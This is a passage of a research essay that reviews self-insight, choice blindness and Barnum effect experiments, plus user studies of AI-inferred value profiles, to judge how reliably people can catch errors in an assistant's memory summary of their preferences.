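A user's reported weights can correlate very highly with the weights inferred from her choices and still contain an error that matters to her. Suppose the flat-hunter's choices imply a weight of 1 on quiet, 0.5 on commute and 0 on seven other attributes, and she reports 1, 0.9 and seven zeros. The correlation is 0.95, mostly because she knows which seven attributes she ignores. But the ratio of quiet to commute is 2 in her choices and 1.1 in her report. The preferred flat changes from B to A when that ratio rises above 1.67, so an assistant that relied on her report would recommend B when she would choose A. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can tell which attributes matter to them and roughly how much, but weaker evidence that they could check a claim that one attribute matters twice as much to them as another.

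People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The decision scientists had predicted 36%. The method matters for priority entries because a user who decides on quiet alone doesn't trade quiet against commute at all, so "twice as much", or any other ratio, describes her wrongly.

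### What outside observers could tell

People might report their priorities accurately without any special access to their own minds, by inferring them from their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired new participants with earlier ones. The new participants saw all of the earlier participant's choices and were paid according to how accurately they reported that person's weights and method. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. These were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the correlations for the people who had made the choices, even though those people were not paid for accuracy.

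The participants might still have relied on something other than introspection, such as memories of earlier house-hunting. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate. The source of the knowledge hardly matters for checking a user model, as long as the user knows something an onlooker doesn't. But the study doesn't show that users know more than a system with data on a hundred of their choices, because it measured their accuracy against the model fitted to their choices. Users are more likely to add information when the system has data on only a few choices or is wrong about the circumstances.

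Accuracy also varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of how introspective they are. An assistant therefore couldn't tell whose approvals to trust by asking users how well they know themselves. Morris and colleagues also caution that real choices rarely come with a table of attributes. Without one, people may find it harder to notice which attributes influence them.

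### Stable reports and less stable choices

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a shorter test called the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. Participants made 14 choices, each among three options with six attributes. They then divided 100% among the attributes to show how much they thought each had influenced their choices. A statistical model estimated each person's weights from their choices, using the whole group's choices to supplement the limited data from each individual.

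The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was between 0.48 and 0.51 for jobs, homes, romantic partners and colleges, and 0.39 for songs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much higher ones for homes in Morris and colleagues' study, because the two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues compared each person's reported weights with that person's estimated weights. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who gave it more weight than others also reported giving it more. Knowing that a mortgage matters more to you than the size of the garden doesn't help much on this test if nearly everyone has the same priority.

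Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of someone's weights, which limits how high the correlation can go. Simulated people who chose exactly as their reported weights implied reached correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65 in the four domains, so real participants were closer to the practical maximum than a correlation of 0.5 suggests. The gap was wider on another measure, with real participants' reported and estimated weights pointing to different options in 14–17% of choices, compared with 6–7% for the simulated people.

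In the first of their three studies, 239 people took the test about homes twice, a day or two apart. Reported weights were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two sessions, compared with 0.47 for the weights estimated from choices. Measurement error accounts for part of the instability. But when the researchers simulated people whose preferences did not change, the estimated weights correlated at 0.75, so they attributed much of the difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently.

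A user approving the same statement twice is therefore weaker evidence that it is accurate than it seems. If she approves "quiet counts twice as much" on Monday, she will probably approve it again on Wednesday, even if her choices have changed in between. She will probably also feel sure of it. Participants' average confidence in their reported weights was around 80 out of 100 in all four domains, including songs (78), where the correlation was lowest.

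Reported weights were still useful for prediction. The weights people reported in the first session correctly predicted their second-session choices 81.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for weights estimated from their first-session choices. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Six numbers from each person were almost as useful as 14 observed choices, though people gave the numbers just after making those choices and might do worse without making them first.

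The song study also tested whether people enjoyed what they had chosen. Participants picked one of three songs from descriptions of features such as tempo and decade, then listened to all three. About 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had picked, not much more than the third expected from guessing. Among the rest, people who knew their weights less accurately tended to lose more enjoyment, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.22).

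### Recognising a policy instead of stating it

A user reviewing a profile only has to recognise whether it fits her, without producing any weights herself. Reilly and Doherty tested something close to this in 1989 and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). Students judged a series of hypothetical cases and later tried to pick out their own set of weights from an array. They succeeded much more often than chance would predict. In the 1989 paper, Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight", although the usual comparison, between the weights students reported and those fitted to their judgments, gave the same poor to moderate results as in earlier studies. Some students had an advantage because they remembered particular numbers they had assigned.

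Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, gave a similar test to 32 British family doctors. As Newell and Shanks describe the procedure, the doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients, each with 13 pieces of information, and had rated how important each piece was. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, their own and 11 from other doctors, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own policy. They did the same with charts of the importance ratings. Doctors included their own chart among the three 48% of the time for fitted weights and 50% for stated ones, compared with 25% by chance. After ten months, they are unlikely to have relied on remembering the numbers.

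The doctors in the study recognised both their stated and their fitted policies about twice as often as chance would predict. This is consistent with Reilly and Doherty's result, although the abstract's report that the doctors were "no better" at identifying their stated policies than their fitted ones can sound like a failure to repeat it.

That is still a modest level of accuracy for a reviewer. If a doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, each of the other 11 charts was there about 23% of the time on average. Counting a place in the top three as approval, the doctors had a catch rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 52%. Suppose a chart has an even chance of being the doctor's own. Approval would raise that chance to about 68%. (The doctors had to approve exactly three charts, so these rates wouldn't carry over to a reviewer who can approve as many as she likes.)

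Recognition may be easier than stating weights because it gives people cues, as a multiple-choice question does, which is why Newell and Shanks consider it the more sensitive test. People also don't have to turn a sense of importance into numbers, and one distinctive feature may be enough for them to recognize their own weights. A doctor who knows she mostly ignores age can rule out every chart with a tall bar for age.

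Most memory summaries help less because they show only one description. The flat-hunter might accept "quiet matters more than commute" because it sounds sensible, even if the reverse would have sounded just as sensible on its own. Experiments on choice blindness have found that people can also miss a description that contradicts what they said earlier.

A second study by Harries, Evans and Dennis recorded which pieces of information 30 family doctors looked at before making decisions. The doctors' ratings of importance resembled what they had looked at, but not how much each piece had affected their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors may know how much attention they pay to information instead of how much it influences their decisions. Similarly, someone looking for a flat might read every noise report and sincerely approve a high weight on quiet, although the reports hardly ever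 change which flat she picks.

### Priorities that shift with the question

These tests all assume that a person has a set of weights to know. But in a report on his research, the psychologist Amos Tversky described extensive evidence that people give systematically different answers to questions that should reveal the same preference. One explanation, his compatibility principle, is that a feature counts for more when it matches the form of the answer. If a website asks the flat-hunter how much rent she would pay for each flat, costs may weigh more heavily in her answers than if she chose between two flats. A priority entry based on one kind of question could then be wrong about the other, even if she answered both honestly and carefully.

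People can also change their answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, though people varied a lot. In a later study of kidney allocation, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), more than 400 participants changed their answers around 6–20% of the time. The models fitted to several participants' choices also shifted significantly.

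Instability on this scale would make short tests less reliable, however efficient they look in theory. In the flat search, two choices narrowed the user's ratio to between 1.5 and 1.67. If each answer had a 15% chance of coming out differently on another day, both would match her usual choices only about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Averaging repeated answers reduces the effect of random changes. But if she has changed her mind, averaging mixes her old priority with her new one, and the system should give more weight to recent answers. The system can't tell from two conflicting answers whether she changed her mind or just answered inconsistently.

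### From listed attributes to broad values

All of this evidence is about priorities among attributes that researchers had already chosen. It can test a value entry such as "values independence" only after someone translates the entry into a particular setting. For example, the entry might imply that the user will accept a smaller flat to avoid a landlord who lives downstairs. If she repeatedly refuses that trade, the translation is wrong for flats, but she may still value independence in her work or relationships.

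The experiments can show that someone gives a lot of weight to quiet and knows it, but not whether the reason is a wish for security, a need to study or a dislike of neighbours.

Values are also supposed to hold across situations, but the main experiments didn't follow people from one kind of choice to another. Cash and Oppenheimer covered jobs, homes, partners and colleges and assigned each participant to only one of the four. Their results can't show whether someone who puts money first when choosing a job also does so when choosing a home, or whether she would know it if she did. Good ratings for an AI-written profile of someone's values can't show this either, because they are also self-reports.

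People may also find it harder to know their own values than to know what matters to them in a kitchen or a commute. Morris and colleagues warn that in choices involving other people, participants may not want to know about their own biases, or may know and prefer not to admit them. Few people have a similar motive to deceive themselves about how much they care about a kitchen. The kidney studies involved moral choices, but they measured whether people gave the same answer twice, not whether they could describe their priorities correctly.

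## Experiments that test whether people notice a false account of their preferences

When the flat-hunter approves the entry "quiet counts twice as much as a short commute", nobody can tell whether she recognised a true entry or missed a false one, because there is no outside record of her priorities to check it against. Researchers can test whether she notices errors by planting one. If she has just said that quiet matters more, and they show her a record in which the commute matters more, the record is false by her own report. The share of such records she rejects is her catch rate. It measures only whether she notices conflicts with her stated preference, but that is the standard she is likely to use when she reads a profile.

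### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to swap the photograph a participant had chosen for the one she had rejected. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face she found more attractive. He then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked her to pick it up and explain her choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he had hidden a second card behind each photograph, so the card he slid across showed the rejected face. His sleeve covered the other card.

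The 120 participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time and very different faces to choose between noticed no more than 27%. Some people justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had really picked. One praised a woman's smile, although the woman in the photograph on the table looked solemn. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

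Participants also overestimated their vigilance. Of those who missed every swap, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them. A user's belief that she would spot a mistake in her profile is therefore poor evidence that she would. But Johansson and colleagues deliberately gave participants no reason to look for errors, and had "no doubt" that most would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them. A page that invites a user to correct her profile gives her at least some reason to look.

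### Reversed opinions

The same laboratory then tested opinions that people might be expected to defend, because a choice between two strangers' faces is a very slight preference. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated 12 moral statements on a clipboard, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered statements with the opposite meaning. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the reversed statements. The ratings stayed on the page, so they now expressed the opposite view. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

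Half the participants rated general principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. That principle is close to a priority entry without a number. The other half rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. Participants spontaneously noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues.

The study doesn't show that broad values are harder to check than concrete opinions. When reversals that people said afterwards had seemed wrong are included, the detection rates are 44% for broad values and 50% for concrete opinions. The gap also disappears once the analysis accounts for politically active participants, who did better on the concrete issues. Strength of opinion mattered more. People were more likely to notice a reversal the further their rating was from the middle of the scale, though they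 still missed 31% of reversals at the ends. Over half of the participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the trick during a Swedish election campaign. While 113 people rated 12 issues that divided the left from the right, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the side they opposed, then stuck it over their answers. He altered about seven answers per person and asked for reasons for about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of these. He then added up the answers with them to show which side they favoured, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side.

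That total resembles a memory summary more than any single answer does, because it draws a broad conclusion from many particulars. Participants who had accepted the false answers had little chance of catching the error by looking at the total, because it followed from those answers by simple addition. A user may be in a similar position if an assistant shows her the summary "values independence" with three misread conversations as evidence. Knowledge from outside the sheet helped some participants. About half of those whose voting intention did not change said they had ignored the total because of their ideology or past votes.

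### When a false answer sticks

The false total also changed the voting intentions people stated afterwards. On a 100-millimetre scale running from one coalition to the other, their intentions moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false result, compared with 2 millimetres in a control group that saw its real answers. This effect may depend on the setting. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which reports a similar experiment in Argentina, found that participants noticed 40% of the altered answers and that nobody who had named a preferred presidential candidate switched to another.

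In the first experiment of *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 students marked their opinions on a tablet, which then moved two of the four answers they reviewed to the opposite side of the scale. The students could change any answer, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. When they rated the issues again a week later, they switched sides from their original answer on 41% of the issues where they had accepted an altered answer, compared with 12% of the issues where the answer was unaltered.

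This comparison exaggerates the effect of the false feedback, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they held less confidently, and those opinions might have changed anyway. A fairer comparison counts all the altered answers, including those that people corrected. About 26% of these were on the other side after a week (0.52 × 41% + 0.48 × 10%), compared with 12% of unaltered answers. The false feedback therefore seems to have flipped about one opinion in seven. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main findings.

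Half of the students had to explain each answer as well as confirm it. They corrected 53% of the alterations, against 44% for students who only confirmed their answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. When students who gave explanations accepted a false answer, their opinion moved almost 10 millimetres further towards it than that of the other students. Asking a user to give reasons for every entry in her profile might therefore do little to expose errors, and might shift her opinions further towards the ones she misses.

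Not every planted preference lasts. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people liked a swapped-in option more a few seconds later, but the effect had gone after a week, as Strandberg and colleagues note. When a false entry does last, a second approval is not a reliable check on the first. Suppose the flat-hunter accepts "a short commute matters more than quiet" and now believes it. She will sincerely approve it again next week, and the entry will then match what she says she wants, but an AI using it may still pick flats that she would turn down after a viewing.

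### Rejected AI answers shown as chosen ones

Companies train assistants partly on people's comparisons between pairs of AI answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in such comparisons. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short exchanges with an AI and chose the better of two possible answers, shown side by side. In half of the rounds, Wu then showed them a single answer on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. In four of these rounds per person, 200 in all, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page did not label which of the two answers it was, and participants could not see the two together again.

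Participants objected in 18 of the 200 rounds (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page swapped in the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That case is less typical than the headline figure suggests. Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they drew on:

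| What the written reason did | Rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the rejected answer shown on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Was too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In over a third of the rounds, people defended the answer they had chosen even though the screen showed the other one. One wrote that the answer went into further detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true only of the one they had picked. Wu interprets this as implicit memory of the choice. A simpler possibility is that these people wrote from memory and never reread the page. If so, they knew what they preferred but didn't check the record, like someone who skims a profile and presses "approve". An earlier study, *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, found the same pattern. Its 100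 participants detected at most 37% of the swaps, and when they missed one, 62% of the reasons they gave matched their original preference.

Wu's coding was strict. A reason counted as a detection only if the participant explicitly mentioned that the displayed answer was the wrong one, so complaints about the answer's quality did not count. Language models did the coding, with manual checks on which answer each reason drew on. Nine people who had not objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the preferences were probably also weak, since participants agreed with the pairs' existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

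Even so, the figure matters for any system that takes a user's failure to object as agreement. Suppose 80% of the entries in a profile are right and its reviewer catches 9% of the wrong ones. Even if she never rejects a correct entry, only 81% of the entries she approves are right.

### People who notice and say nothing

All these catch rates depend on people speaking up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice more than they report. Forty-one people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which eight times presented the rejected picture as their choice and asked them to explain it. They reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the experiment, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to identify the rounds in which they had happened. These later answers raised the total to 92%. Participants'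 pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, even in rounds where they said nothing.

Ten people who had reported no swaps later identified nearly seven of the eight on average. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or the software was faulty.

Grassi and colleagues probably go too far when they argue that their results cast doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. They swapped the picture in half of the rounds where people had to explain their choice, so suspicion could build up quickly, and only ten of the 41 participants reported the first swap. People may also have correctly guessed some of the swaps they identified later, after hearing about the trick. When 23 other people chose between black-and-white faces, they reported 60% of swaps at once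 but could identify only 43% afterwards. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which may explain part of the original result.

The later test also measured how often people raised false alarms. With colour photographs, people picked out 84% of the swapped rounds and wrongly picked 3% of the others. With faces, the rates were 43% and 9%. If 80% of the entries in a profile were right, an approved entry would be 96% likely to be right at the rates for photographs and 87% likely at the rates for faces. Both figures are much higher than we could infer from users simply not objecting, but people achieved these detection rates when they were told that errors existed and asked to find them.

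A system that records only clicks can't distinguish a user who missed an error from one who noticed it and moved on, as Wu points out about the comparisons used in training. This matters because a user who noticed the error may only need an easy way to object, while one who missed it needs a better question.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

An entry can also fail because it applies to everyone, even if it contradicts nothing the user has said. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, warned that some personality descriptions have this "universal validity". Every vertebrate has two eyes, for example, so having them doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. To show that people accept such descriptions as personal, Forer gave a personality test to his class of 39 students (the number given in Colby College's *The Barnum Effect*, 2018). A week later he gave each student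 a description supposedly based on the test. The descriptions were identical, and most of the sentences came from an astrology book.

The students rated the accuracy of their descriptions from 0 to 5. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* reports that the average was 4.3 and that only five students gave less than 4. Replications in the 1970s and 1980s averaged 4.2, according to *The Barnum Effect*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario.

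These students were not necessarily mistaken, since the sentences may have been true of them. But their ratings were not evidence that the test had measured anything about them. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as approval, 87% approved a text that would have suited their neighbours equally well. Such a reviewer's catch rate for texts written about somebody else equals her false alarm rate for texts written about her, so her approval gives no information about which kind she was shown.

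Value entries are the most exposed to this problem. Nearly everyone could agree that they value independence, so approval of that entry does not separate one user from another. Many people would reject "Would pay £100 a month more to avoid a landlord downstairs", so approval of that entry is informative. Scope conditions can be just as uninformative as broad values. One line in the Western Ontario slides describes a person as outgoing at some times and reserved at others, which sounds carefully qualified but leaves out when each applies. "Sometimes accepts noise" has the same fault, which could be fixed by stating the condition, as in "accepts noise if the let is temporary".

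### From the laboratory to a memory summary

How often people noticed the false account varies greatly between these experiments, even when the material is similar. The table also includes a later study, *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019), in which 118 people reviewed political opinions on a tablet.

| What the experimenters altered | Source | Caught at the time | Nearest kind of entry |
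|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between AI answers | Wu | 9% | Preference |
| Choice between faces, by card trick | Johansson and colleagues | 13% | Preference |
| Political opinions, on paper | Hall and colleagues | 22% | Preference |
| Moral principles, on paper | Hall and colleagues | 34% | Value or priority |
| Political opinions, on a tablet | Strandberg and colleagues (2018) | 48% | Preference |
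| Moral issues, on paper | Hall and colleagues | 49% | Preference |
| Choice between colour photographs, on a computer | Grassi and colleagues | 56% | Preference |
| Political opinions, on a tablet | Strandberg and colleagues (2019) | 58% | Preference |

The rates for political opinions alone range from 22% to 58%, so readers can't use the table to rank kinds of entry. The procedure seems to matter at least as much as the kind of entry. Both tablet studies had a visible button for changing an answer, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. The paper study had no such button, though it also differed in other ways, such as how many answers the experimenter altered.

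Laboratory conditions probably make people seem worse at catching false accounts than they would be at home. A participant who objects has to tell a researcher that something went wrong, and she loses nothing by letting a swapped face or a stranger's chat pass. A user reading her own profile has nobody to offend, and a wrong entry may lead to months of bad recommendations. But higher stakes do not reliably help. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants better odds in a prize draw for correct answers and found no effect on reporting. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents caught 11% of swaps at the time if the choice was highly relevant to them and 10% if it was not. Familiarity may matter more. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of the swaps.

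Other features make the laboratory task easier than reviewing a profile. Participants had usually given their real answer seconds or minutes earlier, whereas a memory summary may draw on chats from months ago. The planted opinions also reversed what participants had said, while an assistant's errors can be much smaller. The flat-hunter might well notice "prefers busy streets" but miss "quiet counts twice as much" when it should be one and a half times. And if the assistant inferred a preference she never discussed, she has no earlier answer to compare it with.

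Strength of opinion best predicts who will object, but a system has to measure it carefully. In the 2019 study, people were more likely to make a correction when their original answer was further from the middle of the scale. Ratings of the issue's importance or of people's confidence in their opinion added little beyond that distance, and neither political interest nor a liking for hard thinking clearly helped. When people did make a correction, their new answer was, on average, within 10 points of the original on a 100-point scale. This suggests that people with clear opinions have more trouble noticing the error than correcting it.

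Users are probably better at noticing errors in fact entries, provided the entries concern things they remember. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment that altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and report that participants caught almost all the changes. People are less reliable about distant events. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood, and a significant minority came to believe it after first denying it. An entry such as "Works in Leeds" is much more like the answers about misconduct than the suggested childhood illness.

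These experiments offer only indirect evidence about whether users can check priorities and scope conditions. Reversing one principle, about personal integrity and welfare, changed which of two goods mattered more, but no participant had to judge whether one good counted twice or three times as much as the other. The researchers also planted false statements rather than removing true ones, whereas the usual error with a scope condition is leaving it out. To test whether users notice that error, researchers could delete "if the let is temporary" from an otherwise accurate profile and see whether the user puts it back.

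## User studies in which people judge profiles inferred about them

Studies in which people judge profiles that software inferred about them are closer to the flat-hunter's situation than the card tricks are, but most of them judge a profile's correctness only by the person's own verdict. They can show whether a profile feels accurate to the person it describes, but few included profiles that the researchers knew to be wrong, so few can show whether she would catch a wrong one.

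### A month of small talk turned into a profile

In a detailed study of value entries by Yun and colleagues, twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Most were students or recent graduates recruited through the researchers' own networks. Day's instructions were to behave like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants talked about work, recipes, games and exams, and sent about 160 messages each. They also filled in Schwartz's values questionnaire, which has 57 short statements, such as that it is important to the person to care for nature. They rated each statement from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire measures 19 values, with three statements for each.

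In a long interview, participants then judged what an AI had inferred from their chats. They began with a graph of topics. Software had cut each chat into overlapping groups of four messages, and the AI had picked two topics from each group and placed them near one of six areas of life, such as work or leisure. The average graph had 110 topics. Participants could click on a topic to see the messages it came from and the AI's reasoning.

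Participants later rated how far they agreed that the graph accurately represented their values. The average was 3.95 out of 5, and 18 of the 20 agreed. The ratings measure an overall impression, and the standard is lenient because the graph consisted mostly of things people had said. Someone who sees "cheap chicken recipes" and remembers the conversation will recognise the topic whatever it implies about her values. Nobody saw a graph made from another person's chats. They would probably have spotted one at once, but by remembering what they had and hadn't talked about rather than by judging the values it showed.

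A graph can also represent the chats accurately but give a lopsided account of the person. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her would be about her job.

### Answers written in the user's voice

The next part of the interview came closer to planting errors. An AI answered five questions as though it were the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone and asked what the wealthy owe to society and whether community bonds matter more than individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three as questions to ask a possible friend. The AI gave four answers to each question, each based on different material. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was "like me", without knowing which material it was based on.

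| What the AI based its answer on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month of chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Randomly chosen values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants clearly preferred the answers based on real information about them. But the answers based on random values still scored close to 3.5, the middle of the scale. A participant who could tell that these answers described nobody in particular should have scored them much lower. Some participants said the answers were pleasant, or general enough to fit any set of values, which is a mild form of the Barnum effect. Random values will also match some of a person's real ones by chance.

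The averages and their spread allow a rough estimate of catch rates. If a rating of 4 or more counts as approval and the ratings follow a bell curve, participants approved about 87% of the answers based on chats, 53% of the random ones and 25% of the opposite ones. The catch rate is then 47% for random answers and 75% for opposite ones, with a false alarm rate of 13% if all the chat answers were right. If 80% of the answers in a set were right and the rest were random, approval would raise the chance that an answer was right from 80% to 87%, or to 93% if the rest were opposites.

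Even these figures may overstate the reviewers' ability, because participants judged style and content together. In one example from Yun and colleagues, the opposite answer about community is in stiff, formal prose, while the other three are chatty. A participant could reject it for its style without thinking about freedom. Users checking a memory summary written in neutral prose would not have that clue.

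One participant gave a 6 both to an answer based on his chats and to its opposite, explaining that "they're not contradictory". He has a point, because someone can care a great deal about both community and freedom. Agreeing with a statement in favour of each doesn't show which she would give up for the other, and neither do the value entries in a profile.

### The AI's questionnaire and the user's own

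In the last part of the interview, participants saw how the AI had rated the 57 statements on their behalf, using only the chats. For each participant, the researchers drew one chart from the AI's ratings and one from the participant's own, then asked which better represented their values, again without labelling the charts. Fifteen people chose their own chart and five chose the AI's. If participants had been guessing, 15 or more of the 20 would have chosen their own only about 2% of the time, which suggests that as a group they were not just guessing.

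The five who preferred the AI's chart may have been right. The test uses people's own answers as the standard, but these participants thought their answers were wrong. One realised that she had misread some statements about leadership. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of any scale and that the AI's stronger ratings suited her better.

On individual statements, the AI gave the same rating as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. But two people choosing numbers from 1 to 6 at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, since 16 of the 36 possible pairs are that close. Yun and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

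| Value | AI within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 75% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| A safe and stable society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |

Freedom to develop one's own ideas is close to the entry "values independence". The AI's ratings of this value were within one point of people's own three-quarters of the time, but they were almost useless for identifying who cared about it more than others. This is probably because nearly everyone rated it highly and so did the AI, which tended to overestimate this family of values. Approving "values independence" would then have been correct but uninformative. The AI's ratings of humility were often further from people's own, but they were more useful for identifying who was humble.

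Some disagreements were about wording. The AI rated one woman 6 on wanting never to be shamed, because she had told Day that she lived as if embarrassed to exist. She rated herself 3, explaining that she didn't really care what other people thought. The AI had confused private embarrassment with concern for public image. Another participant found it hard to rate wanting a "secure and stable" country because she worried that it sounded Republican.

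People interpret value words differently even when they aren't judging themselves. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts on X expressed the same 19 values. Raters first completed a training exercise and passed a short test. Two people's ratings of the same post across the 19 values had an average correlation of only 0.20. For instance, everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed a lot about whether it expressed humility. Small differences can lower this correlation a lot, because most ratings are zero and a small change can reorder the rest. Raters' own values seemed to affect what they saw. For eight of the 19 values, raters who held the value more strongly were more likely to find it in a post.

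Epstein and colleagues then trained a model to predict each person's ratings, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions. On posts the model had not seen, its predictions correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.33, which was closer agreement than people had with each other. A person's own ratings are a sensible standard for what a word means to her, but they described posts, not her own values, and raters never reviewed the predictions. The study is more useful as a warning that a user may sincerely approve an entry such as "values humility" while taking it to mean something different from the claim that shapes the assistant's answers to her.

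### Silence read as indifference

The AI had to rate every statement in the questionnaire, including those on subjects that had never come up. A doctoral student had given a 5 to a statement about wanting the country to be secure and stable. The AI gave it a 2 and explained, in the first person as if he were speaking, that this was not really something he thought about. The student agreed, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

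Yun and colleagues regard this as a clear case of automation bias, and nothing in the chats counted against his original answer. In the blind comparison, before he had seen any of the AI's reasons, he had picked his own chart over the AI's. He may have discovered something true about himself, or he may have been agreeing to please the interviewer. But what he conceded is consistent with a rating of 5, since most people rarely think about running water and would be very upset to lose it. How often someone thinks about a thing can differ from how much it matters to them, as it seemed to for the family doctors whose importance ratings matched what they looked at better than what changed their decisions.

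The mistake here was to infer from his silence on the subject that he doesn't care about it. Such inferences are sometimes sound, depending on how likely people who care about a subject are to bring it up.

Suppose half of all users care about national security. In a month of small talk, perhaps 10% of those who care would mention it, and 2% of those who don't. The chance that a silent user cares is then

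(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 48%

Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a user cares about quiet at 50%, and she then spends a month discussing flats without mentioning noise. If 90% of people who care about quiet would have raised it, and 20% of the others, the chance that she cares falls to 11%. Her silence about national security is almost no evidence of whether she cares about it, because people rarely raise it when discussing flats. With so little evidence, the student should have been rated "unknown", which the six-point scale doesn't offer.

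Chats can also contain evidence about a subject they never mention. The AI gave another participant a 5 on the same statement, matching his own answer. It cited his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and he was struck by how precise it was.

Users have trouble catching errors of this kind because there is no misquoted message for them to recognise. Two other participants received a 2 for caring about nature after rating it much higher themselves. One objected because he had talked about meditation and thought the connection was obvious. The other had given herself a 5 but accepted the lower rating as fair because she wasn't doing much for the environment. She was now judging herself by what she did rather than by what she would say about herself. Both participants at least had a rating to react to, whereas a memory summary would probably leave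 nature out, and the user would have to notice the gap.

### Objections about degree

According to Yun and colleagues, how strongly the AI said participants held a value affected their judgements more than the order in which it ranked their values. One man called the AI's attempt a good try but said he would not have given a 6. The researchers don't count how many objections were about degree and how many were about direction, so this finding is an impression from 20 interviews, though a believable one.

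The simplest explanation is that the AI usually got the direction right, which left participants only the degree to dispute. The interface also helped by showing the AI's rating beside the participant's own and labelling the pair "similar" or "different", so participants only had to say who was right. Someone who reads "cares about how others see her" in a memory summary has no ratings to compare.

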